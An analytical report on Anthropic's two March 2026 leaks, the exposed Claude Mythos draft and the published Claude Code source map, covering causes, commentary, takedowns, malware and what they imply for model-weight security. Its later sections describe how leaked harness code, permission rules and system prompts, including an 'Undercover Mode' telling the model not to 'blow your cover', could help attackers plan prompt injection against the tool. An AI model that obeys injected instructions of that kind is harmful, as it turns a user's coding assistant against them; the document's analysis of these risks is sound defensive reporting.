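The most important document was the announcement, which existed in two versions, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. According to The Decoder, the two were otherwise the same, and whoever changed the name had missed the subtitle of the Capybara version, which still announced Claude Mythos. Both versions said the name was meant to evoke "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas." That explanation is an odd fit for the name Capybara, which supports The Decoder's guess that Anthropic was still choosing between two names for one model.

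Another document, a PDF, described an invitation-only retreat for the chief executives of large European companies, to be held over two days at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside that is now a hotel and spa. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend. The guests would hear from politicians and policymakers about how businesses were adopting AI, and would try unreleased Claude features. The PDF did not name the guests, but its details about a real private event could have helped someone write a more convincing phishing email.

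There was also an image whose title mentioned an employee's "parental leave". Fortune did not report what the image showed. The exposure was small, but it concerned a private person, and it seems unlikely that anyone meant the image to be public.

Anthropic told Fortune that the files were "early drafts of content considered for publication". That description fits the Mythos announcement but not the parental-leave image. It fits the retreat PDF poorly, because Anthropic might have sent the PDF to guests but was unlikely to post it on its blog.

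The company also said that the leak did not involve its "core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". Nothing in Fortune's description of the files contradicts this. They included no model weights, and the weakness in the CMS let strangers read website content but did not give them access to the computers that run Claude. However, a spokesperson gave this assurance for an article published on the same night that an outsider told Anthropic about the old versions, so the company may not yet have known everything that strangers could read.

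Anthropic attributed the leak to human error and an issue with an "external" CMS tool. The tool's supplier chose a permissive default but also offered private datasets on its paid plans, and Anthropic was responsible for choosing between them.

Fortune also asked whether AI had caused the mistake. Other technology companies had recently had problems with AI-generated code and AI agents, and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its software development with Claude. The spokesperson said the issue was "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools". (Cowork is another Anthropic AI product.) Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, since people forgot to change default settings long before AI could write code.

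### What the draft said about Mythos

At the time, Anthropic sold its models in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the most capable. The draft introduced a fourth size, larger and more expensive than Opus, and said that Anthropic had finished training the first model of that size. The new model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

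The draft's strongest claims were about hacking. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The concern was about both Mythos and its successors, including those that other companies would build.

Anthropic had reason to take this seriously. In February 2026 it had released Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown flaws in software already in use. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic had also caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, with a weaker model than Mythos, in a campaign to break into about 30 organisations. Nolan reports that the company then spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning the accounts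 and notifying the affected organisations.

After the leak, Anthropic described the model more cautiously than the draft had. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing it with a small group of customers and called it "a step change" and the most capable model Anthropic had built. The spokesperson mentioned only "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity, and did not repeat the draft's claims that Mythos was far ahead of every other model and that defenders might fall behind. A company has good reason to be careful when answering a journalist about a leak, so the softer wording is weak evidence that Anthropic doubted its own draft.

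The draft proposed to deal with the danger by giving defenders a head start. Anthropic would first offer the model to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned about the model's near-term cybersecurity risks. Access through the API would then expand gradually, both for safety and because the model was very expensive to run and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

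A head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws faster than competitors can build similar models, and if attackers can't get the model in the meantime. A thief who copied the weights could start looking for flaws as soon as the defenders did, or sooner. The leaked plan therefore relied on the same security that commentators began to question when they noticed the irony of the leak.

Anthropic largely kept to the plan. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it limited access to a small group of organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, would get access so they could strengthen their security before a wider release.

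## The charge of irony and the replies to it

Commentators immediately saw the irony. Anthropic had written that its new model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and the public found out because the company had left its own website files open. In the Futurism article *Anthropic Just Leaked Upcoming Model With “Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks”*, Tangermann called this "enormously ironic" and hoped that the new model had not been in charge of security for the company's blog. The solomonneas.dev blog post *Claude Mythos* blamed the leak on someone who "forgot to flip a toggle."

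The leak was ironic, but irony alone is not a criticism. People who point it out could be making any of three charges, some much stronger than others: that Anthropic was careless, that it was hypocritical, or that a model so good at security should have prevented the leak.

### Carelessness and hypocrisy

Carelessness is the easiest charge to establish, because Anthropic more or less admitted it by blaming human error. Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents ‘Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,’ Much to Pentagon’s Pleasure* called the open CMS "a pretty embarrassing oversight". Choosing the wrong setting is a small mistake that one person can make, but the company's failure to notice it afterwards is worse.

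Five days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that this had happened to the same product once before, just over a year earlier. The repeated leaks made it much harder to defend the CMS error as an isolated mistake.

A mistake makes a company hypocritical only if it breaks a standard the company demands of others or claims to meet. In the draft, Anthropic warned about what attackers could do with Mythos and its successors, but it did not claim that its own systems were safe. A company can be right about a danger and still be poorly protected against it. Anthropic's detailed public promises about security concerned model weights, and the CMS leak did not break them.

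A milder complaint is fair, though it does not make the warning insincere. Axios described Anthropic as a company that "sells itself as the safety-first AI lab", and Anthropic promised in the draft to act with "extra caution" when it released Mythos. It also planned to let selected organisations use the model first, which meant everyone else had to trust the company to keep it away from attackers. Outsiders therefore have good reason to care how Anthropic runs even its less important systems.

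### Whether Mythos should have prevented the leak

The joke about Mythos guarding the blog depends on the assumption that a model good at hacking would also be good at managing a company's settings. Anthropic had praised the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which make a program do something its makers did not intend. The CMS worked as intended when it served data that was set to public, so a model could have reviewed all of its source code and correctly reported no flaw.

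The setting did not match what Anthropic wanted to keep private, and a model can detect such a mismatch only if it has been told what the company wants. In Gold and Lyngaas's CNN report, *Anthropic’s next model could be a ‘watershed moment’ for cybersecurity*, Evan Peña of the cybersecurity firm Armadin said that advanced models are good at researching flaws and writing code to exploit them, but that a human hacker has a better idea of which information is most valuable to an organisation. A model working for the defenders would have the same difficulty, because it can't determine that a launch announcement is secret this week and will be public next month unless someone tells it.

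Even so, a much simpler automated check could have caught the error. Every night, a script running outside Anthropic's network could have requested every document the CMS would provide without a login, compared that list with the pages on the public website, and reported anything that appeared only in the CMS. The Mythos draft would have been in the report the morning after it became readable. The script would not have needed AI, although Claude could have helped to write it. After the leak, the iter.ca investigator used Claude to retrieve text from the same CMS.

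The check would also have listed every unpublished file, most of which were apparently harmless leftovers, and an employee might have skimmed the list and moved on. Someone would have needed to narrow the results, perhaps by searching them for the names of unreleased models.

In its defence, Anthropic told Fortune that the error was unrelated to Claude or any of its other AI tools. A critic could reply that the tools should have been involved, since Anthropic sells software that can look for exposed files and either had not used it on its own website or had not acted on the results.

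### The Pentagon official's post

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to the news by posting, "Umm…hello? Is it not clear yet that we have a problem here?" Gizmodo took him to mean that the leak proved Anthropic could not be trusted.

Michael was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, described Michael as leading the administration's fight. He had accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and argued that a business should not decide what the armed forces can do. Oreskovic reported that a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation just before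 the leak became news, and said that it seemed "Orwellian". The leak then gave Michael something to use against Anthropic.

Michael may also have had a financial interest. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) carried a report by the news outlet the Lever, which found from his financial disclosures that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in a competitor of Anthropic. Gizmodo identified stock in Perplexity, another AI company. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, he had also owned shares in xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, but sold them in January for between $5 million and $25 million. He therefore no longer stood to gain from xAI's success when the leak happened.

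Gizmodo concluded that Michael's concern was almost certainly not genuine. It cited his ties to Anthropic's competitors and noted that the Pentagon had itself added a journalist to a Signal group chat where officials were sharing war plans. Neither his motives nor the Pentagon's lapse shows that he was wrong about the security problem.

Gizmodo's better argument was that the Pentagon had been fighting to use Claude more than Anthropic wanted, which would be strange if it thought the models were a security risk. Judge Rita Lin reasoned similarly in August, when she struck down the designation as "illegal and baseless". *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that Lin found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

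That reasoning works well against an accusation of sabotage but less well against a worry about leaks. A military that relies on a model has good reason to worry about an adversary stealing it, so the Pentagon could consistently want Claude and doubt Anthropic's ability to protect it. Michael's post is weak mainly because the leak was poor evidence for either concern. An open website database does not suggest sabotage, and it has little bearing on military secrets because, as Gizmodo noted, most military uses of Claude run, or are supposed to run, in separate secure environments.

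Michael returned to the subject in June, after President Trump issued an executive order on AI. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported that he thought AI companies must protect their models and was concerned about models being weaponised. This is some evidence that he meant what he posted in March, although an official can easily say such things. The court's ruling had left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

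### Whether the leak was a publicity stunt

Gizmodo also called the episode "a pretty good ad for Anthropic." Readers learned that the company had a model it was reluctant to release because the model was so powerful. Around the same time, the Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was considering going public later in the year. Potential investors would be glad to hear about such a model. Still, Gizmodo saw little reason to believe that Anthropic had exposed the files on purpose.

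The files also support the view that the leak was an accident. A company staging a leak had no reason to include an image about an employee's parental leave, or the details of a private event for chief executives whose business it wanted. The Decoder had noticed that the announcement existed under two names, with the wrong name left in one subtitle, which looks like unfinished work. Anthropic officially announced the model just twelve days later, so a staged leak would have gained it very little time and would have made it look incompetent at security just before a launch that was largely about security. An accident explains all of this more simply, though a hoaxer could have added some mess on purpose.

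Even an accidental leak can mislead, because people tend to assume that leaked documents are candid. The most important document in this leak, the Mythos draft, was a launch announcement that Anthropic had written for the public, so its claims deserved as much scepticism as any other company's announcement. Solomonneas.dev contrasted the leaked material with "marketing copy optimized for launch day" and described it as internal planning that contained frank assessments of the risks, which was wrong about the Mythos draft. Tangermann was more sceptical, noting that AI companies routinely promise that their next model will surpass everything before it and that OpenAI's GPT-5 had been a disappointment.

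Accusations of hype became more common after the official launch on 7 April, when Anthropic declined to make Mythos generally available. The blogger rodtrent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, called the decision "textbook hype engineering". On this view, a model that outsiders cannot test produces headlines without the risk of disappointing users, and the attention helps Anthropic sell its other products. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, had called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI itself had promoted its language model GPT-2 in 2019 while withholding it as too dangerous. The article saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's approach too, but accepted that the caution might be justified.

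A warning can be good marketing and also true. In April, Mozilla said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had invented the danger, though it does not prove the company's claim in the draft that Mythos was far ahead of every other model.

### Similar leaks at other companies

Fortune's first article on the leak already included facts that could be used to defend Anthropic. In it, Nolan listed other technology companies that had accidentally exposed internal or unreleased material.

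| Company | What outsiders could see | How it became visible |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2018 | Names of new iPhones | A public file listing the website's pages |
| Apple, 2025 | The code of the redesigned App Store website | Debugging files that Apple had left active |
| Epic Games and Nintendo | Pre-release images and game material | Servers for delivering or testing content |
| Google | Internal documentation | Public web addresses |
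| Tesla | Data associated with its vehicles | Misconfigured servers run by other companies |

These examples are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic was unusually careless. If Apple and Google make such mistakes, one mistake does not show that a company is worse than its peers. But the examples do not show how common such mistakes are. Nolan does not estimate how many companies configured their systems correctly, and journalists rarely write about those that did.

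Whether the comparison excuses Anthropic depends on which secrets are in question. The Mythos announcement was much like the name of an iPhone, commercial news that the company planned to release soon. It would be unreasonable to expect Anthropic to guard its blog drafts far more strictly than Apple guards its product names just because Anthropic also stores dangerous models elsewhere.

Apple's 2018 leak revealed new phones a few hours early. But if Anthropic was right about Mythos, a similar mistake with its weights could give criminals a tool that defenders were not ready for. An error rate that is acceptable for phone launches would be far too high for protecting such models, even if every other company had the same rate.

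The excuse is also getting weaker. Forgotten public files used to be fairly safe because few people had the patience to look for them. The AI coding tools that Nolan mentions can now do much of the searching, so the same mistake is more likely to lead to a leak. Anthropic sells one of these tools, Claude Code, so it had more reason than a games company to expect this. It could also have searched its own files first, and more easily than an outsider, because it knew which supplier stored them.

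### Whether Mythos should have been a secret

There is a case that the public should have known about Mythos earlier, although much of the commentary treated the leak purely as a failure. Anthropic's employees had been using an early version since 24 February. joanv, a user of the forum LessWrong, found the date in the model's system card, the technical document Anthropic published at launch, and noticed that Anthropic had replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy the same day.

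Anthropic had released its *Risk Report* with the new policy. The policy requires such a report to cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Other users therefore asked whether the February report should have discussed Mythos. One suggested that the extra risk might not have been clear when employees first got access. Another replied that the system card mentioned "very significant capabilities progress" during training, so the company must have had some idea of what it had built.

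The matching dates are weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding its own rule, though they look suspicious. As one participant pointed out, Anthropic could have delayed internal use by a day, and Mythos would then clearly have fallen outside the report. The more important problem is that Anthropic itself decides whether an internal model is risky enough to report. Employees used Mythos for a month before the public learned of it, by accident.

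On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Private warnings let a company inform people who can act, while not alerting attackers, but they reach only the people the company chooses. In late April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, did not have Mythos, although other government agencies were using it. A hospital or a small software company could hardly count on a private briefing if the country's main cyber defence agency could be left out.

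The leak gave such organisations at most twelve days' extra notice, assuming it did not change the launch date. It also gave them little to act on, because the draft as reported described the general danger rather than specific flaws they could fix. They had already received other warnings. According to Gold and Lyngaas, OpenAI had said in December that its upcoming models posed a "high" cybersecurity risk. In January, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skills used AI tools, including Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries.

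Shlomo Kramer, who founded the security company Cato Networks, told CNN that the next OpenAI and Google models would follow Mythos, with open-source Chinese models a few months behind. If Kramer was right, defenders needed to prepare for a generation of models and did not much need to know the name of the first one. A developer can warn them of this without revealing a particular product, as OpenAI did in December.

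Most of the specialists in these news reports had something to sell. Kramer's company offers protection against attacks, and so does Palo Alto Networks. A Palo Alto Networks executive had told Euronews that AI made human identities easier to breach. (Davies does not name the executive in *What is Anthropic's Mythos?*) Investors nevertheless saw Mythos as a threat to such companies. According to solomonneas.dev, shares in Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell about 6 percent on 27 March, and Tenable's fell 9 percent. The blog mentions an analyst who thought the news should eventually increase spending on security.

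The fall in share prices is a reason to either keep a model properly secret or announce it early. Anyone who found the Mythos draft before Fortune reported on it could have sold these shares before other investors knew about it, and either approach would have prevented that.

Joe Lin, co-founder of Twenty, which sells offensive cyber capabilities to the US government, told CNN that China and other adversaries were looking for any advantage and might use leaks of American AI models to improve their own cyber weapons. Lin's business gives him an interest in how seriously the government takes its rivals. The risk he described is a strong reason to protect weights, training methods and any unfixed software flaws that a model discovers, but a weaker reason to hide a model's existence. A rival could learn from the draft that Anthropic had got much better results from a larger and more expensive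 model, but not how to build one.

The draft helped potential thieves by telling them which model to look for. Anthropic accepted that risk on 7 April, when it publicly described Mythos as too good at finding software flaws for a general release. Despite the risk, developers should probably disclose that such a model exists, and roughly how dangerous it is, when their employees start to use it.

Early disclosure would bring back the suspicion that Anthropic is seeking publicity, since warning people about a secret model also advertises it. Anthropic could reduce that suspicion by publishing the warning as a routine entry in a risk report, with test results and without promotional language.

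## 31 March 2026: Anthropic publishes Claude Code's source code by mistake

Claude Code, which Nolan described as perhaps Anthropic's most popular product, runs on a developer's own computer. It sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers, and the model returns instructions to read files, edit code or run commands. On 31 March 2026, five days after Fortune revealed the Mythos draft, the security researcher Chaofan Shou posted on X that anyone could download the tool's full source code. Anthropic had published it by accident in a routine update.

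### How a debugging file exposed the code

Developers install Claude Code from npm, a public package registry that lets anyone install or update a program with one command. To release a new version, a company uploads a bundle of files called a package, and everyone who installs the program receives every file in it. A file included by mistake therefore becomes public immediately.

Anthropic normally ships Claude Code in a form that is hard to read. Its source code is written in the programming language TypeScript, with meaningful names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a build tool strips out the comments, shortens the names and packs everything together. This "minified" code runs just as well, but when it crashes, the error message points to a spot in an unreadable file. Engineers then need a source map, a file that matches each piece of minified code to the original line. Customers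 have no use for this file, which *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares to a translation key.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the tool uses software called Bun, which generates source maps by default. Anthropic could still have kept the map out of the package by giving npm either a list of files to leave out or a list of the only files to include. The second list is safer because a new kind of file stays private until somebody adds it, but it doesn't help if the list names a whole folder that contains the map.

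Accounts differ on where the readable code was. *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, says it was in the source map itself. Axios and InfoQ reported that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both may be right, since a source map can contain the original code as well as addresses. If strangers could download the archive, Anthropic had made a second mistake by not restricting access to it. Anthropic would then have had to block access to the archive as well as remove the package from npm.

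Reported figures for the size of the leaked code differ slightly. Zscaler, another security company, gives about 513,000 lines in 1,906 files. InfoQ and Trend Micro give about 512,000 lines, probably the same count rounded differently, and the news reports rounded it to 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March instead of 31 March, possibly because of time zones.

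### What the code revealed

The leaked code was Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and limits what it may do. InfoQ counted roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission rules, and about 46,000 lines of code for handling exchanges with the model. The code also included system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's request.

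Readers could also see what Anthropic was planning. Companies often ship unfinished features switched off, controlled by settings called feature flags. Zscaler counted 44 of these flags, more than 20 of them for unreleased features. The table lists some of the features and internal mechanisms that InfoQ and Trend Micro described.

| Name in the code | Purpose |
|---|---|
| KAIROS | Keeps Claude Code running in the background, where it can act without a new request |
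| autoDream | Reorganises the tool's notes on a project while the user is idle |
| ULTRAPLAN | Apparently moves complex planning from the user's computer to the cloud |
| Undercover Mode | Keeps internal information out of staff contributions to public software |
| ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC | Adds fake tool definitions to mislead competitors who train models on Claude's traffic |

There was also a virtual pet called Buddy, which came in 18 species and had a score for snark.

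Undercover Mode got the most attention. According to VentureBeat, its instructions to the model included "Do not blow your cover." InfoQ noted the irony that Anthropic had built a system to stop its AI from leaking internal details and then leaked the system. But Undercover Mode governed only what Claude wrote in public projects, not which files went into a package.

The anti-distillation code may have been a more serious loss. Fake tool definitions work only while competitors don't know they are fake, and after the leak, anyone collecting Claude's outputs could learn what to filter out. Anthropic could change the fakes, but it would have to assume competitors understood the method.

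The code also mentioned Capybara, the other name for Mythos in the leaked announcement. Roy Paz of LayerX told Nolan that this was further evidence that Anthropic was preparing a launch. He expected the model to be the most advanced on the market. He also thought Anthropic might offer a fast and a slow version, because the model appeared to have a larger context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A few references in the code are weak evidence for these predictions. Trend Micro also described Capybara as a new model, with a context window of a million tokens, while InfoQ took the name to mean a variant of Claude 4.6. Anthropic had already confirmed by then that it was testing a new model, so the code added little beyond these technical hints.

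The leak included no model weights. A one-terabyte weight file would be about 17,000 times the size of the source map, and Claude Code has no need to contain one. Anthropic also said that the release had exposed "no sensitive customer data or credentials". Outsiders could test this statement better than most of the company's assurances, because thousands of them were reading the code and had reason to look for working keys. Zscaler listed weights, user data and "safety pipelines" as not exposed. The permission rules in the harness, which are also a kind of safeguard, did become public.

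### The dispute over the cause

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach." It was fair to say there was no breach, since nobody had broken in, but Anthropic did not explain in this statement why one person's error was enough to cause the leak.

Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. He compared the checks at large companies to a vault that needs several keys, and said that at Anthropic "it seems that the process wasn't in place". Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards.

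Paz's two suggestions don't fit together very well, because an employee can't bypass a process that doesn't exist. Anthropic's denial, if accurate, rules out a shortcut but makes a missing process more plausible. If employees followed the normal procedure and the source map still reached the public, the procedure had no effective check for such files. That is arguably worse news for customers than a shortcut, because the company would have to redesign the procedure rather than just forbid shortcuts.

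Fortune later updated the article with more comment from Anthropic and "clarifications of some technical details by one of the sources". It did not name the source or list the changes. In the current version, Paz says that direct access to Anthropic's models may not be the greater concern. This could be a softened form of an earlier remark, but that is a guess. His account of the cause is an outsider's opinion, since nothing in the article suggests that he had seen Anthropic's release process.

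A suitable check would have been easy to set up. InfoQ mentions an npm command that lists the contents of a package without publishing it. A script could run that command before every release and stop if it found a source map, or if the package had suddenly grown by tens of megabytes. Ng (2026), in *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*, recommends that someone independent verify a package's contents before publication. Ng prefers to keep a person involved, but a script seems better as the first check because people can get careless.

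### The February 2025 precedent

Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Code in February 2025. Nolan reports that an early version exposed its original code, which showed how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic removed the software and took down the public code.

Code from Claude Code had already spread on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In a takedown notice, Anthropic (2025) complained about a project called OpenAGI. Its creator said he had built it from TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package and had removed the login requirement. Anthropic listed that project and 11 copies, but GitHub removed 15 repositories (shared projects) because people were still making copies when the notice arrived.

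Sources disagree on how often this had happened. Axios called the 2026 leak the second in just over a year, while InfoQ wrote that it was "reportedly the third instance of this class of error". InfoQ also says that several versions in 2025 contained full source maps, so the difference may depend on whether one counts versions or episodes.

One such error is weak evidence about a company. If a manual step goes wrong once in 250 releases, which is a respectable record for a person, a team that publishes every working day will still leak its code about once a year. But after the first leak, Anthropic knew that this could happen and which product was at risk, and it had removed copies. The second leak shows that any changes it made after the first either did not cover this case or did not last.

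Anthropic may have fixed the original settings and later changed its build tools, and a new default could have brought the problem back. The sources do not show whether this happened. Even if it did, a check on the finished package would have caught the map, whichever tool produced it. The repeated mistake is therefore good evidence that Anthropic lacked a reliable final check on this product, but much weaker evidence that its engineers were unusually careless.

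In March 2026 Anthropic again promised measures to prevent a recurrence. When InfoQ wrote about the leak in April, the company had not publicly described any specific steps beyond withdrawing the affected versions.

### Why this leak could do more damage

Fortune judged the source code leak potentially more damaging to Anthropic than the leak of the Mythos draft, which described a product that Anthropic was about to announce anyway. The code showed how an existing product worked, and some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness instead of the model. Competitors could study the harness to improve their own tools, and developers could build free versions. Axios called the leak "a free engineering education" for competitors but did not expect it to sink the company.

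Paz was more concerned about security. He thought details of Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes could help skilled attackers understand how the company deploys its models and look for ways around the safeguards.

Claude Code's users had a more immediate problem. Zscaler warned that the source code made it much easier to exploit known flaws that let a malicious project run commands or steal keys when a developer opened it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ raised the related danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. An attacker who knows where the defences against this are, and how Anthropic words its own instructions, has less to guess. The reasoning is sound, although Zscaler sells protection against such attacks. Defenders can read the code too, but only Anthropic can fix the official version.

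Another commenter objected that "anyone who really wanted that already had it." Customers had always received the minified code, which included the prompts as readable text, and outsiders had partly reverse-engineered the tool before. OpenAI, a leading competitor, also deliberately publishes the source code of Codex CLI, its comparable coding tool, which makes it hard to regard a harness as one of a company's most valuable assets.

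The objection applies well to the prompts and the general design, but less well to the comments, original names and code structure, which make half a million lines far quicker to understand. Fortune's cautious "potentially" seems about right. The most likely harm was commercial, and it would shrink as Anthropic released the planned features and rewrote the code.

### Copies, takedowns and malware

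Within hours, developers had copied the code to many GitHub repositories. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that encourages websites to remove material quickly when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a court order.

GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that they included copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public for Claude Code. Despite the article's title, 8,100 was the number of repositories, not notices. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer lost a copy that contained no leaked code, only his edit to a published file. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called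 this an abuse of the law.

The overreach probably came from how GitHub handles such requests. As in 2025, it acted against a whole network of linked copies. The 2025 network had 15 repositories, but this one seems to have included Anthropic's own public project and every copy developers had made of it. Within hours Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, and GitHub could restore the rest.

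The takedowns could not contain the code. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. The result, Claw-Code, received about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online at the end of April.

It is unclear whether Claw-Code was legal. Companies that copy a product's functions lawfully often use separate teams, one to describe what the original does and another to write new code without seeing the original code. Jenkins doubted that an AI rewrite achieves this separation and thought Claw-Code was probably a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic's own claim also has a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote around 90 percent of Claude Code, and US copyright law does not protect work that a machine created on its own. It is unsettled how much human direction is enough for protection. The leak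 did not confirm the percentage. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, used the leaked code as evidence of how large such products can get, but did not treat press reports as a measure of how much of the code AI had written.

Criminals also used the publicity to spread malware. Zscaler found a repository that offered the leaked code with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026), the repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code" before it was removed.

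Trend Micro scanned 104 repositories with related names, all created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two were spreading malware. The same criminals had probably been at work since February, using the names of more than 25 other products as bait. They switched to Claude Code within a day, relying on news of the leak without needing anything from Anthropic's code.

For about three hours on 31 March, npm also carried malicious versions of axios, a software component unrelated to the news site of the same name. Claude Code depends on axios, so anyone who installed or updated the tool in those hours may have given an attacker remote control of their computer. InfoQ described the attack as unrelated to the leak.

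## What the two leaks showed about the security of model weights

Neither leak exposed any model weights. Anyone who concluded in March 2026 that Anthropic's weights were unsafe was inferring that a company careless with a website and a software package was probably careless with its models too.

The inference doesn't depend on a connection between the website and the computers that hold the weights. The same executives decide how much to spend on protecting each, and the same company hires and trains the staff and pushes them to work quickly. Anthropic's protections for weights also consist largely of settings, such as which programs a laptop can run or where employees can store a file. In March the company twice failed to notice that a tool was making private material public, and outsiders pointed out both mistakes. An equally bad mistake on a system that outsiders can't see could last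 much longer.

The reply is that blog drafts, code packages and weights sit in different systems, run by different people under different controls. Two-person approval and a cap on outbound data protect the weights but not the blog. A mistake in a CMS or package registry also tends to publish something, because that is what those systems are for. Since a weight server should refuse nearly everyone, a mistake there is more likely to lock out an engineer, who will report it. Some mistakes will let in too many people instead, but an intruder would still have to get past other controls.

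Both arguments can explain the leaks, so it is hard to choose between them. A company that is careless about everything would leak drafts and code, but so would one that had assigned its best security staff to the weights and neglected its website. A month before the CMS leak, Holden Karnofsky suspected that Anthropic had concentrated on a few security measures at the expense of duller ones, which gives some support to the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the leaks might be slightly good news about the weights, although Karnofsky's worry was that the duller measures protect the weights too.

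### What the weights have in common with a website

A company can't protect copies it has forgotten. Anthropic seems not to have known what its CMS was making public, and it left old versions readable even after it had looked. This is evidence of poor record-keeping, but only for small files. A forgotten copy of a model's weights would probably be noticed sooner, because storing a terabyte is expensive, while keeping an old banner costs almost nothing.

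Anthropic has more models to keep track of than its product names suggest. Its February *Risk Report* listed 19 Claude models, as well as customised versions, versions for national security work and an unstated number of internal research models. It also said that no internal model was more capable than Opus 4.6. That may have been true when written, but such a list goes out of date quickly. Employees started using Mythos the day the new policy took effect.

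Unsafe defaults contributed to both leaks. The CMS allowed anonymous reading unless a customer turned it off, and the build tool produced source maps unless someone disabled them. Engineers who set up servers for weights also use other companies' tools, which have their own defaults, so the March leaks are relevant to the security of weights. They are weaker evidence than they might be because controls such as the allowlist on employees' laptops deny by default. The risk with those controls comes from exceptions, which Anthropic was still working on in May 2025.

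Layers of security also help, but how much depends on whether mistakes share a cause. Suppose two controls protect a file and each has a 10 percent chance of being set wrongly. If the errors are unrelated, both controls fail 1 time in 100, but that rises to 1 in 10 if the same misunderstanding causes both errors. A company that habitually trusts defaults therefore gets less protection from its layers than it would if the errors were unrelated, which is probably the best reason to take the March leaks seriously.

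Anthropic also depends on outside suppliers for its website, its package releases and its weights. It made the March mistakes itself while using suppliers' tools, so they are very weak evidence of how well Amazon guards a server and better evidence of how carefully Anthropic reads a supplier's documentation. Anthropic has limited sight of what happens in some of the places that hold copies of its models. Its national security models run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Anthropic wrote that it did not monitor their use. Users of those clouds need security clearances, so these may well be the best-guarded copies of all. In April, Fortune covered the reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. That case is more relevant to supplier security than either March leak, although it involved access to the running model and not a copy of the weights.

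A proper review before release would have stopped both leaks. Weights don't go through such a review, because Anthropic does not publish them. The nearest equivalent is the second employee who approves a request for access, and nothing in March tested whether that employee reviews requests carefully. A publishing mistake could still expose weights indirectly, if the released package contained a password or key for a more sensitive system. Anthropic said that the Claude Code package contained no credentials, but without a reliable check, a later package might contain them.

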